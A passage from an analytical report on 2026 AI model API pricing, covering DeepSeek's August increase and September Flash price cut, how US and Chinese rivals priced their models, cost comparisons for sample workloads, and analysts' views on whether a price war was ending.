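Moonshot was still short of computing power, so selling more tokens would not be easy. It planned to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. Li observed in *单Token降价撞上Agent高消耗，Kimi K3.1 Pro上线48小时即致歉，补偿25%用量* ("Cheaper tokens meet hungry agents") that this could move some of the load to customers' own machines.

Zhipu could afford to keep its prices because it had already raised them while its costs were falling. In the first half of 2026, its revenue rose 400% to 954 million yuan ($140 million) and its average API price roughly doubled, according to Cyzone. The company said processing a token cost 80% less than at the start of the year. Its API gross margin was still only 24.6%, so it had limited room to cut prices unless costs fell further. However, that margin is for the whole half-year and would only partly reflect recent savings.

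MiniMax had even less room to cut prices. Its revenue grew by 283% to $117 million in the first half, but its gross margin was 17.8%, TMTPost reported. If it had cut all its prices by 20% without selling more or reducing its costs, it would have lost money on its sales even before paying for research. DeepSeek, with a gross margin of 82.9% on its API, could have made the same cut and still charged far more than its direct costs.

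MiniMax introduced a new model, M3.1 Flash, without changing its price per token. The model uses sparse attention even in the layers where M3 did not. MiniMax said it was nearly three times as fast and that agent tasks cost customers 70% less. In one trial that TMTPost described, M3.1 Flash finished a programming job in about 55 minutes, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash took 121 minutes. The two models used different coding tools, and each run cost about 6.5 yuan ($0.95).

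StepFun and iFlytek had little to gain from matching DeepSeek's increase because they depended less on selling tokens to developers. StepFun wants to earn money by putting its models in phones and cars, and TMTPost suggested that StepFun used low task costs and open weights to attract device makers. iFlytek sells to schools, hospitals and legal institutions, which often care more about keeping data on their own premises than about the price per token.

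## How did US competitors respond?

US companies were already cutting prices before DeepSeek's increase, and they made further cuts after it. OpenAI made its largest cut on 30 July, a week before DeepSeek warned its customers of the increase and two weeks before it published the new prices. OpenAI therefore can't have been responding to the increase, though it may have been responding to DeepSeek's low prices. No US company is known to have publicly linked any of its prices to the increase.

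The table separates price cuts on existing models from new models that cost less than earlier ones. A price cut lowers customers' bills automatically, but a cheaper new model saves money only for customers who switch to it, which usually means retesting their software. Paired prices are for input and output, in US dollars per million tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
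| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna from 1 and 6 to 0.20 and 1.20 | Price cut |
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra from 2.50 and 15 to 2 and 12 | Price cut |
| 6 August | DeepSeek | Warning of a "significant" increase | |
| By 10 August | xAI | Lower prices for some Grok models | Price cut |
| By 10 August | Anthropic | Opus 5 at 5 and 25, the same as Opus 4.8 | New model |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Sonnet 5 kept at 2 and 10 | Cancelled increase |
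| 17 August | DeepSeek | New prices take effect | |
| 21 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol from 5 and 30 to 4 and 20 | Temporary price cut |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol at 2 and 10, GPT-6 Luna at 0.10 and 0.50 | Cheaper new models |
| By 22 September | Google | Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash at 0.75 and 3.75 until 31 December | Temporary price |
| By 6 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra at 1 and 5 | Cheaper new model |
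| By 21 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra at 8 and 40, compared with 10 and 50 for GPT-6 Astra | Cheaper new model |

### OpenAI's July price cuts

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three sizes, from most to least capable: Sol, Terra and Luna. Willison (2026) recorded Luna's launch price as $1 for input and $6 for output. Three weeks after making the models generally available, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged.

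OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credited the cuts to greater efficiency. OpenAI had used Sol to rewrite the low-level code that runs the model on its processors, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol had also run hundreds of experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* attributed the second gain to speculative decoding, the technique behind DeepSeek's DSpark.

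Those two gains could explain the cut to Terra but not the cut to Luna. If both applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would lower its cost per token by about 30% (0.80 divided by 1.15 is 0.70). If a batch of Luna's tokens had sold for $1 and cost 20 cents to process, the saving would cut the cost to 14 cents. At the new price of 20 cents, OpenAI would make 6 cents instead of 80, so it would have to sell about 13 times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit.

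OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, so its total savings may have been much larger than 30%. But it already knew about most of them when it set Luna's price in June. The company may simply have accepted a smaller margin. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that OpenAI would have enough usage to pay for training without very high margins, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

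Reporters put more weight on competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* noted that price cuts often come months after a launch, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. The Decoder said this pressure had probably played a part, along with Microsoft's promotion of its own models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's. The Standard's *OpenAI slashes prices of smaller models amid rising AI spending scrutiny* pointed to businesses questioning large AI bills.

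There is good evidence that US customers were moving to Chinese models. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens US firms used on OpenRouter in one week in July. The head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models.

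OpenAI faced competition from Anthropic as well as from Chinese models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on 11 June that OpenAI was considering price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. At the time, DeepSeek's 75% discount had been permanent for less than three weeks. Efficiency probably made the July cuts affordable, but competition better explains why OpenAI cut Luna's price so soon and by so much.

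On 6 August, the day of DeepSeek's warning, OpenAI announced unlimited free text chats with Luna for users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. In *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*, Lv (2026) described this as a more aggressive step after the July cut had failed to keep developers. In the first days of that week, developers on OpenRouter used 11.31 trillion V4-Flash tokens and 3.54 trillion Luna tokens.

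That is weak evidence of failure, because Luna had been cheap for only a week and OpenRouter's figures leave out OpenAI's direct customers. Free chats don't lower a developer's API bill. OpenAI must have planned an offer to about a billion people before that day, so the shared date is probably a coincidence.

### Anthropic's prices

Anthropic did not cut the price of an existing model in July or August. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* lists the new model at $5 and $25, the same as Opus 4.8. Several news reports counted Opus 5 as part of the price competition because it came close to Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model, at half the price. On one coding test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. Existing Opus customers got a better model for the same price, and Fable 5 customers could save money by switching to Opus 5.

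Anthropic also cancelled a price increase. It had launched Sonnet 5, its mid-priced model, at introductory prices of $2 and $10, and planned to charge $3 and $15 from 1 September. On 10 August it made the introductory prices permanent, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*, which gives no reason. Customers avoided a 50% increase and kept paying the same prices.

The decision came four days after DeepSeek's warning. Anthropic could have taken advantage of DeepSeek's higher prices by going ahead with its own increase. It may have hoped to attract DeepSeek's customers, but Sonnet 5 was too expensive for most of them. Even at the August peak price, V4-Pro's output cost less than half as much as Sonnet 5's. OpenAI's Terra, which had just dropped to $2 and $12, was a much closer competitor to Sonnet 5.

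Anthropic appears to have lowered the price of its Opus models in September. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token as the new Opus 5.5. That would put Opus 5.5 at about $4 and $20, a fifth less than Opus 5.

### Meta, xAI and Google

Meta entered the market with cheap new models. In July it released Muse Spark 1.1 without open weights, a change from its usual practice, at a price Axios described as aggressive. By 10 August it had followed with a low-cost Muse Spark 1.2, according to B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026), an AFP report. Franzen's September price comparison listed both versions at $1.25 and $4.25, close to V4-Pro's peak prices. Meta also listed a "Contributor" rate of $0.10 and $0.20 for the newer versions, the lowest price in the comparison.

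xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did cut the prices of some existing Grok models, AFP reported, though it did not name them. Since the report came out on 10 August, xAI had acted before DeepSeek published its new prices. xAI had also launched Grok 4.5 in July at what Luna cost before its cut. By September, Grok 4.7 cost $2 and $6, or twice that for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens.

Google released three efficient Flash models in July. By 22 September it was selling Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low prices of $0.75 and $3.75, but both prices were due to double on 1 January 2027. A developer choosing a model for a long-lived product would have to budget for the higher price.

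US companies were also taking customers from one another. Luna's input price had matched that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but the July cut reduced it to a fifth of Haiku's. The cut also made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison (2026) moved a demonstration site from the Google model to Luna that day.

Observers disagreed about whether this was a price war. Axios described a "full-scale price war" in July, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) also called it a price war. Jack Gold, a technology analyst, told AFP that it was price competition but not yet a price war. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and needed to start showing a profit.

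### OpenAI's prices after the increase

The first US discount after DeepSeek's increase came from Vercel, a reseller. On 17 August, it began selling GPT-5.6 Sol at half price through its AI Gateway for a month, as Zheng (2026) announced in *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month*. Four days later, OpenAI cut its own price for Sol to $4 and $20. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described OpenAI's cut as a promotion that would last until at least 21 November.

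OpenAI's discount on Sol came at the right time to be a response to DeepSeek, but Sol was an unlikely model to discount for that purpose. Its output still cost five times as much as V4-Pro's at peak, so few people leaving DeepSeek over its prices would have chosen it. Luna was the obvious model to offer them, and OpenAI left its price unchanged. The discount did make Sol cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 5, whose output had previously cost $5 less than Sol's. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers*, citing Reuters, mentioned both Anthropic and Chinese models as growing competition.

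A temporary discount is also hard to explain by efficiency, because savings from better software don't expire after three months.

OpenAI later extended the promotion, and by 6 November its price list gave the end date as 30 November. The extension mattered little by then, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September at half the promotional price. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that the prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were permanent, and the company again credited more efficient processing and caching.

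The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) described the launch as a price cut, but the models were new, and customers who stayed on GPT-5.6 still paid the old rates. The article also noted that OpenAI released the new models 90 minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. OpenAI could not have developed them in response, but it could have held the announcement until after Anthropic's release.

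Coding agents gained more than the headline prices show, because OpenAI also made cache-hit input cheaper. Its price fell from $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol, a tenth of that model's full input rate, to $0.10 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was on OpenAI's price list by 21 November, cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for input and output and 60% less for cache hits, at $0.40. DeepSeek's August cache discount was still larger, with cache hits priced at a thirtieth of the full input rate.

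Together, these changes narrowed the price gap between the two companies' larger models. In July, Sol's output cost 34 times as much as V4-Pro's. By late September, GPT-6 Sol's output cost 2.5 times as much as V4-Pro's at peak and five times as much off-peak. DeepSeek's peak increase narrowed the gap more than OpenAI's cuts did, because DeepSeek raised its output price to 4.5 times its earlier level, while OpenAI cut its own to a third.

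### Was Luna cheaper than V4-Flash?

Before 17 August, V4-Flash was cheaper than Luna for every type of token, even after OpenAI's 80% cut. Afterwards, which model was cheaper depended on the time of day and the workload. The table applies Luna's old and new rates, from the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*, to the earlier mixed job (90% cache hits) and coding agent (98% cache hits).

| Model | Cache-hit input | Cache-miss input | Output | Mixed job | Coding agent |
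|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, before 30 July | 0.10 | 1.00 | 6.00 | $29.00 | $14.30 |
| Luna, from 30 July | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.20 | $5.80 | $2.86 |
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 | $1.93 | $0.62 |
| V4-Flash, August off-peak | 0.0073 | 0.22 | 0.66 | $3.74 | $1.38 |
| V4-Flash, August peak | 0.0147 | 0.44 | 1.32 | $7.48 | $2.76 |

At peak, Luna cost 9% less than V4-Flash for output, less than half as much for cache-miss input, and about a third more for cache-hit input. If output made up 2% of the tokens, Luna was cheaper at peak unless cache hits made up more than about 97%.

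Off-peak, V4-Flash was cheaper than Luna for nearly all work. Luna was cheaper only for work with almost no repeated text and very short answers, such as sorting new documents into categories, because its cache-miss input cost two cents less per million tokens. American offices work mostly in DeepSeek's off-peak hours, so they could usually still save money by choosing V4-Flash. At any hour, the mixed job cost half as much on Doubleword's V4-Flash as on Luna.

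These totals leave out a charge that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. OpenAI bills new input that it stores for reuse at 1.25 times the normal input rate, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol*. On Luna, this would add as much as 40 cents to the mixed job and about 8 cents to the coding agent's bill.

They also assume that both models need the same number of tokens, which is unlikely. One model may reason longer or take more steps to finish a job. OpenAI also warns in its rate card for business customers that a higher reasoning effort setting can raise the total cost even though the price per token stays the same. And if a cheap model gets a job wrong, the customer may have to pay for the job twice.

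Before the increase, Huatai Securities estimated that V4-Flash cost about 65% less than Luna per token but only 57% less per task, Lv reported. This implies that V4-Flash used roughly a fifth more tokens per task. The increase at least tripled every V4-Flash price at peak hours, so the same task would have cost at least 30% more on V4-Flash than on Luna. Off-peak, it would have cost between about a third less and a tenth more, depending on the mix of tokens.

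In September, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, less than even the off-peak rates of DeepSeek's newly released V4.1-Flash, which were $0.15 and $0.60. DeepSeek still charged less for cache-hit input, so the mixed job was slightly cheaper on V4.1-Flash off-peak, at about $2.50, than on GPT-6 Luna, at about $2.70. At peak, the job cost about $5 on V4.1-Flash.

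## Why did DeepSeek cut prices again in September?

On 10 September 2026, 24 days after the August increase, DeepSeek cut its Flash prices by 11% to 60%, depending on the type of token. It did not cut V4-Pro's prices. On the same day, it released V4.1-Flash, a new model that it said was cheaper to run. The evidence mostly supports lower running costs as the reason for the cut, though DeepSeek had also lost traffic since August and faced cheaper rivals.

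### The new Flash prices

DeepSeek began testing an unfinished V4.1-Flash on 8 September and told developers in its official chat group that the model was stronger, faster and cheaper. Some of them guessed that prices would fall, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek官宣降价，最高降幅60%* (2026) ("DeepSeek announces price cuts of up to 60%"). DeepSeek announced the cut the next morning, and it took effect at noon on 10 September, Beijing time.

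DeepSeek cut the price of cache-hit input by 60%, cache-miss input by 33% and output by 11%. Peak rates remained twice the off-peak rates. In yuan, off-peak input returned to its price from before the August increase, but output still cost twice as much as it had then. Yicai described the change as a partial reversal.

The table shows what the earlier mixed job and coding agent would cost under each Flash price list. The mixed job uses 90 million cache-hit, 8 million cache-miss and 2 million output tokens, and the coding agent uses 98 million, 1.5 million and 0.5 million. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens, with yuan in brackets. The September dollar prices come from *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) by Yotta Labs, which rents out processors and sells access to DeepSeek's older models.

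| Flash price list | Cache-hit input | Cache-miss input | Output | Mixed job | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 August, all hours | 0.0028 (0.02) | 0.14 (1) | 0.28 (2) | $1.93 | $0.62 |
| August, off-peak | 0.0073 (0.05) | 0.22 (1.5) | 0.66 (4.5) | $3.74 | $1.38 |
| August, peak | 0.0147 (0.1) | 0.44 (3) | 1.32 (9) | $7.48 | $2.76 |
| September, off-peak | 0.003 (0.02) | 0.15 (1) | 0.60 (4) | $2.67 | $0.82 |
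| September, peak | 0.006 (0.04) | 0.30 (2) | 1.20 (8) | $5.34 | $1.64 |

The mixed job cost 38% more off-peak than it had before August, mostly because the charge for output rose from $0.56 to $1.20. At peak, it cost 2.8 times as much as before August. But DeepSeek had made weekends off-peak in late August, so peak prices applied for only 35 hours a week. For a program running evenly all week, the job would have cost about $3.23 on average, two-thirds more than under the old prices.

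After the September cut, off-peak input still cost customers paying in dollars 7% more than before August, because DeepSeek had set its old dollar prices at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar and the new ones at about 6.7.

The cut saved proportionally more on agent work than on the mixed job. One developer told Yicai that it might lower the cost of his agent work by about 40%, close to the 41% saving for the coding agent in the table. The mixed job became 29% cheaper. Real traffic is probably more like the coding agent's. DeepSeek's December figures, reported by ifeng Tech, show that 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache, compared with 98.5% for the coding agent and 92% for the mixed job.

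### Why V4.1-Flash costs less to run

DeepSeek (2026) wrote that V4.1-Flash "lets us serve more users at a lower cost" and that it was passing on the savings. The model is larger than V4-Flash, with 552 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) compared with 284 billion. But it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small part of its network for each token. V4-Flash used 13 billion parameters per token, while V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

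#### New input

A model passes text through a stack of layers, each refining the output of the one below. Normally every input token goes through every layer, but in V4.1-Flash nearly all of the input goes through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The upper layers get most of their information about the input from the output of the 20th layer, as DeepSeek explains in its technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

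The upper layers still process the end of the input because they need detailed information about the most recent text. In the version that LMSYS (2026) describes for SGLang, its software for running models, these layers process at most the last 128 tokens of each chunk of input. For a new 100,000-token document, skipping the upper layers for the rest of the input removes nearly half of the calculation, which lowers the cost of cache-miss input.

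#### Cached input

Cache-hit input needs almost no calculation, so its cost comes from storing and loading saved results. As a model reads each token, it produces intermediate results that it looks up again when it processes later tokens. If the provider keeps those results, the model doesn't have to read the same text twice. But the provider has to store them on drives until the customer's next request, then load them into fast memory next to the processor and leave them there while the model answers.

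V4.1-Flash's stored results take up 890 bytes of fast memory per token, about a quarter as much as V4-Flash's. A 100,000-token conversation needs about 89 megabytes instead of 356. On drives, it takes up about an eighth as much space as it did with V4-Flash. DeepSeek can store more conversations on the same drives and load each one faster. A processor can also work on more conversations at once, which spreads the cost of the equipment over more tokens.

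DeepSeek achieved this in several ways:

- Groups of layers share one set of stored results, where each layer of an ordinary model keeps its own.
- The model stores most of the shared numbers in about four bits each instead of eight, which nearly halves their size.
- DeepSeek no longer saves the detailed results for the most recent text to its drives. When a customer returns, the system recalculates them from the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek found that this had a negligible effect on the model's answers.

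But the model itself takes up about 510 gigabytes, three times as much as V4-Flash, and a host has to load all of it before serving anyone. Yotta Labs estimates that a host needs eight large processors to run it, whereas V4-Flash fitted on two. On a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, V4.1-Flash would still leave room for about 690 million tokens of stored context, compared with about 270 million for V4-Flash. These context estimates are rough calculations from file sizes and ignore other uses of memory.

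An operator with many customers can fill that space, but a small host may not have enough traffic to justify the bigger server. DeepSeek invited companies planning large deployments to contact it if they had about 2,000 processors and a storage cluster. The new design may therefore have helped DeepSeek compete with the small hosts that had undercut its V4-Flash prices.

### Did lower costs cause the price cut?

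The price cuts roughly follow the savings from the design. DeepSeek cut the price most for the type of token whose storage had shrunk most, and least for output tokens, which now each take more computation.

| Type of token | Change from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-hit input | 75% less fast memory and about 88% less drive space for stored context | −60% |
| Cache-miss input | 38% fewer parameters used per token | −33% |
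| Output | 23% more parameters used per token | −11% |

The number of parameters used is only a rough guide to cost. Output could have become cheaper to produce even with more parameters in use, because smaller stored results let each processor generate more answers at once.

But even without lower costs, DeepSeek could probably have charged the September prices for the old V4-Flash and still covered its direct costs. Its API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of the year, when it charged the same yuan price for Flash input as it did off-peak in September, and half as much for output.

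The new design mattered more because DeepSeek was short of servers. A model that serves more people with the same processors reduces the need to limit use through high prices. The shortage had not ended by 21 October, when Shan and Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek could not buy the computing power it needed.

#### Pressure from competitors

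DeepSeek did have cheaper rivals, such as the small models that Zhipu and Alibaba had released on 26 August. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash also scored slightly higher than V4.1-Flash on the Artificial Analysis index, 42 to 40, according to Yotta Labs.

DeepSeek made its largest cut to cache-hit input, for which its off-peak price was already less than a quarter of Zhipu's full price. After the cut, its off-peak output still cost 43% more than GLM-5.3-Flash's, and its cache-miss input still cost 25% more. DeepSeek was therefore not matching its rivals' price lists, but it may have been protecting its lead among people running agents, who use mostly cache-hit input.

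Later events also count against the idea that DeepSeek set its prices in response to competitors. On 22 September, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna below V4.1-Flash's off-peak rates for both cache-miss input and output. DeepSeek left its prices unchanged, even when it updated the model in October.

#### Pressure from customers

Customers' response to the August increase also gave DeepSeek a reason to reconsider it. Traffic to its servers through OpenRouter had fallen by more than a third, while estimated payments were no higher. If DeepSeek's direct customers reacted the same way, the company had lost users without earning more.

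However, a company with too few servers might have welcomed some of that fall. Developers had also complained more about V4-Pro's new prices than about V4-Flash's. If DeepSeek had been giving in to complaints, it would probably have cut V4-Pro's price too, but it cut only the price of V4-Flash, the model it had redesigned.

DeepSeek could not have developed V4.1-Flash in response to the August reaction. It trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images and then on agent tasks, which would have taken far longer than 24 days. It may therefore have known in August that a cheaper model was close and raised V4-Flash's price to limit demand until then, but there is no direct evidence that it planned this.

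Fundraising doesn't explain much either, because it could account for the August increase as well as the September cut. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* ("V4.1 Flash is official, and the model price war continues") that by September DeepSeek was seeking 50 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) in a second funding round and considering a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Investors might want faster growth, which favours low prices, or higher revenue per token, which favours high ones.

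#### What evidence would settle it

Three kinds of internal information would help separate the explanations:

- **How busy DeepSeek's servers were in early September.** If they were full, the new model probably made the cut possible by freeing capacity. If many were idle, lost demand is a better explanation.
- **When DeepSeek chose the September prices.** A decision made before 17 August could not have been a response to customers leaving, and one made before 26 August could not have been a response to Zhipu's and Alibaba's new models.
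- **What each model cost to run on the same processors.** A price cut much larger than the fall in costs would suggest outside pressure.

DeepSeek has published none of this, but it did give one revenue figure in December, when it reported that V4.1-Flash brought in about 117.9 yuan ($17) per hour for each Huawei processor at off-peak prices. At that rate, a processor would bring in about 1 million yuan ($150,000) a year. DeepSeek did not say how much the processor, its share of the data centre and its electricity cost, so the figure doesn't show the profit. If DeepSeek does list its shares, its prospectus should reveal more about its margins.

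### The plan to replace V4-Pro

DeepSeek also planned to stop offering V4-Pro until a successor, V4.1-Pro, was ready. Requests for V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash, and customers would pay the Flash price. For the mixed job, the off-peak bill would have fallen by 76%, from $11.22 to $2.67.

Many developers did not want the cheaper model. Caixin's *DeepSeek发V4.1-Flash取代V4-Pro 价格下调* (2026) ("DeepSeek replaces V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash and lowers prices") reported that the developer community objected to DeepSeek making the decision for its users. Software that specified V4-Pro would have received answers from a different model with no change to its code. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) pointed out that this would affect anyone who had tested a product on V4-Pro, and that a better average score didn't guarantee better results on a particular customer's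 task. It accepted that redirecting requests was less disruptive than letting them fail.

DeepSeek justified the plan by saying that V4.1-Flash was better than V4-Pro on all key measures, including performance, cost and speed. Its own test results were more mixed:

| Test | What it measures | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work through a computer's command line | 90.6 | 87.9 |
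| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 36.8 | 42.7 |

A customer running a coding agent would probably have got better results for less money, but someone using V4-Pro to answer difficult science questions might have got worse answers.

The plan would have cost DeepSeek less than the prices suggest. V4.1-Flash uses about a sixth as many parameters per input token as V4-Pro's 49 billion, and about a third as many per output token. Its off-peak price was 22% of V4-Pro's for cache-miss input and 30% for output. DeepSeek would therefore have earned about as much per unit of computation as it did with V4-Pro, and could have used the freed processors to serve more customers. This is another sign that it was short of computing power.

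DeepSeek announced the change on 9 September and revised the plan twice in the next two days. On 10 September it emailed customers that it was postponing V4-Pro's withdrawal until noon on 14 September, Beijing time, and asked them to report any problems they found when comparing the models. The email appears in lionkor's forum post *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (2026). On the evening of 11 September, DeepSeek announced that it would keep offering V4-Pro after the 14th because users had asked for it, and that billing would not change, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) ("DeepSeek will continue to offer the V4 Pro API"). It also promised notice of any later change, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) ("DeepSeek will continue to offer the V4 Pro API after 14 September").

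DeepSeek therefore withdrew the plan before it took effect. Yotta Labs found the same statement in DeepSeek's documentation, and Vantage still recorded V4-Pro traffic on DeepSeek's servers on 27 November. The confusion may have lasted because DeepSeek's launch announcement still included the original plan in November. Several news reports from 10 September also describe the switch as settled, including The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

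This is the clearest case of customers persuading DeepSeek to change a decision, but they were asking to keep a model, even at its higher price. V4-Flash customers didn't get that choice, because DeepSeek withdrew the model on 10 September and redirected requests for it to V4.1-Flash. Anyone who wanted the original had to run the open weights or find another host.

### Prices and chips up to December

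DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October without changing its price. Yotta Labs reported that the new version wrote shorter answers and finished tasks faster, so some customers' bills may have fallen anyway. The new version's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose to 42.6, almost the same as V4-Pro's, so customers had one less reason to prefer the older model.

V4-Pro stayed at its August prices. By late November, DeepSeek had not listed a V4.1-Pro among its releases or given a date for one. Its latest listed release, on 13 November, was a set of tools that lets developers add features such as web search and speech recognition to their apps. DeepSeek is not known to have changed its Flash prices again by early December.

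DeepSeek was also using more Huawei processors. On 30 September it released software that helps developers run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on those chips, and said that Ascend 950 processors were already handling substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the typical wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic ran on Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or perhaps 2027.

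It is unclear whether these chips contributed to the September price cut. In its announcement, DeepSeek credited the model's design and did not mention Huawei. In April it had forecast that V4-Pro would become much cheaper once Ascend 950 systems were available in large quantities. By December the chips were serving customers, but V4-Pro still cost more than it had in the spring.

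## What do price averages and analysts say about the price war?

Some analysts predicted the end of the price war before DeepSeek had raised any prices. By November, banks and newspapers disagreed about whether it was over, paused or still going. Several of them cited one of two averages showing that Chinese token prices had risen sharply, but almost all of that rise came before August.

### Verdicts before the new prices

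In June, most forecasts were for lower token prices. Analysts quoted in Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) expected price cuts to continue because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. JPMorgan forecast that the price per token would fall by more than 40% over the next 12 months, according to Song and Wen's *Token"降价潮"将席卷全球？* ("Will a wave of token price cuts sweep the world?", 2026).

Goldman Sachs wrote on 3 July that Chinese model makers were returning to more rational pricing because demand was strong and computing power was running short. Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek高峰涨价意味着什么?* (2026) ("What does DeepSeek's peak-hour increase mean?") took the note as a sign that the aggressive price cutting since late April might be ending. Goldman was commenting on the peak-hour surcharge that DeepSeek announced in June and never charged. China Entrepreneur cited Goldman's view in a 7 August article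 about the coming increase, so readers could easily have mistaken it for a judgement on that increase.

Two more assessments appeared after DeepSeek's 6 August warning of a price increase but before it said how large the increase would be. Chen's *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (2026), published on 7 August, said that Chinese developers were beginning to move away from aggressive price competition. Two days later, the Morgan Stanley analysts Gary Yu and Lydia Lin argued that competition was moving from price to capability, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国模型正"走出"价格战，"走向"智能战* (2026) ("Chinese models are leaving the price war for an intelligence war").

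Yu and Lin argued that price cuts are a poor long-term strategy. Companies with a top model can release a cheap, smaller one at any time, while those with a middling model can't easily build a top one. Better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for training the next model. Yu and Lin therefore expected each new generation of Chinese models to cost more.

They also noted that open-weight licences were becoming stricter. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement. Such terms make it harder for other hosts to undercut the developer's prices, which they can still do with DeepSeek's models.

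Later launches haven't supported the prediction of rising prices. Between mid-October and early December, Chinese companies mostly priced new models the same as their predecessors, and Moonshot and Alibaba priced theirs lower. Yu and Lin may still be right that stronger models earn more, since K3.1 Pro cost many times as much per token as the cheap models released in the same weeks.

### Verdicts after the new prices

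On 14 August, Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called the increase a break from the long price war. Two days later, JPMorgan wrote that it was better to invest in a company whose models were among the most capable than in one that relied on low prices. According to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek定价灵活性 API提价改变竞争格局* (2026) ("DeepSeek's API price increase changes the competition"), the bank preferred Zhipu, whose new model had improved, to MiniMax, which had gained mainly because DeepSeek's increase eased the pressure on it.

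Investment banks write such notes to help clients choose shares, so the notes focus more on which companies can make money than on what customers pay. Banks that agree price competition is easing can still disagree widely about who will benefit. Morgan Stanley's target price for MiniMax shares was HK$900, and JPMorgan's was HK$260.

KB Securities, a South Korean broker, did not think the price war was ending. It described the increase as an interim adjustment from "ultra-low" to low prices, according to Asia Business Daily's *Are AI Stocks Really Overpriced?* (2026). KB reasoned that China wanted AI to be cheap and widely available, and that DeepSeek's open weights would let other hosts undercut any large increase.

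KB's note is dated 14 August, but it did not take account of the prices DeepSeek had published the night before. It expected them to no more than double, whereas V4-Pro's output price more than doubled even off-peak. KB did name three things to watch, and the new price list can be checked against them:

- A larger increase for V4-Pro than for V4-Flash would suggest that DeepSeek was giving up its low-price strategy. The two models' input and output prices rose by the same percentages, except that V4-Pro's cache-hit price rose much more.
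- A large increase for cache-hit input would upset the low-price structure. Cache hits had the largest increase on the list.
- Dropping the difference between peak and off-peak rates could limit the effect of the increase. DeepSeek kept it.

By KB's own tests, the August increase was more than a mild adjustment. KB's view fits the Flash models better after 10 September, when DeepSeek returned the off-peak cache-hit price to its old level in yuan. KB was also right about open weights, as other hosts soon handled most of the DeepSeek traffic on OpenRouter.

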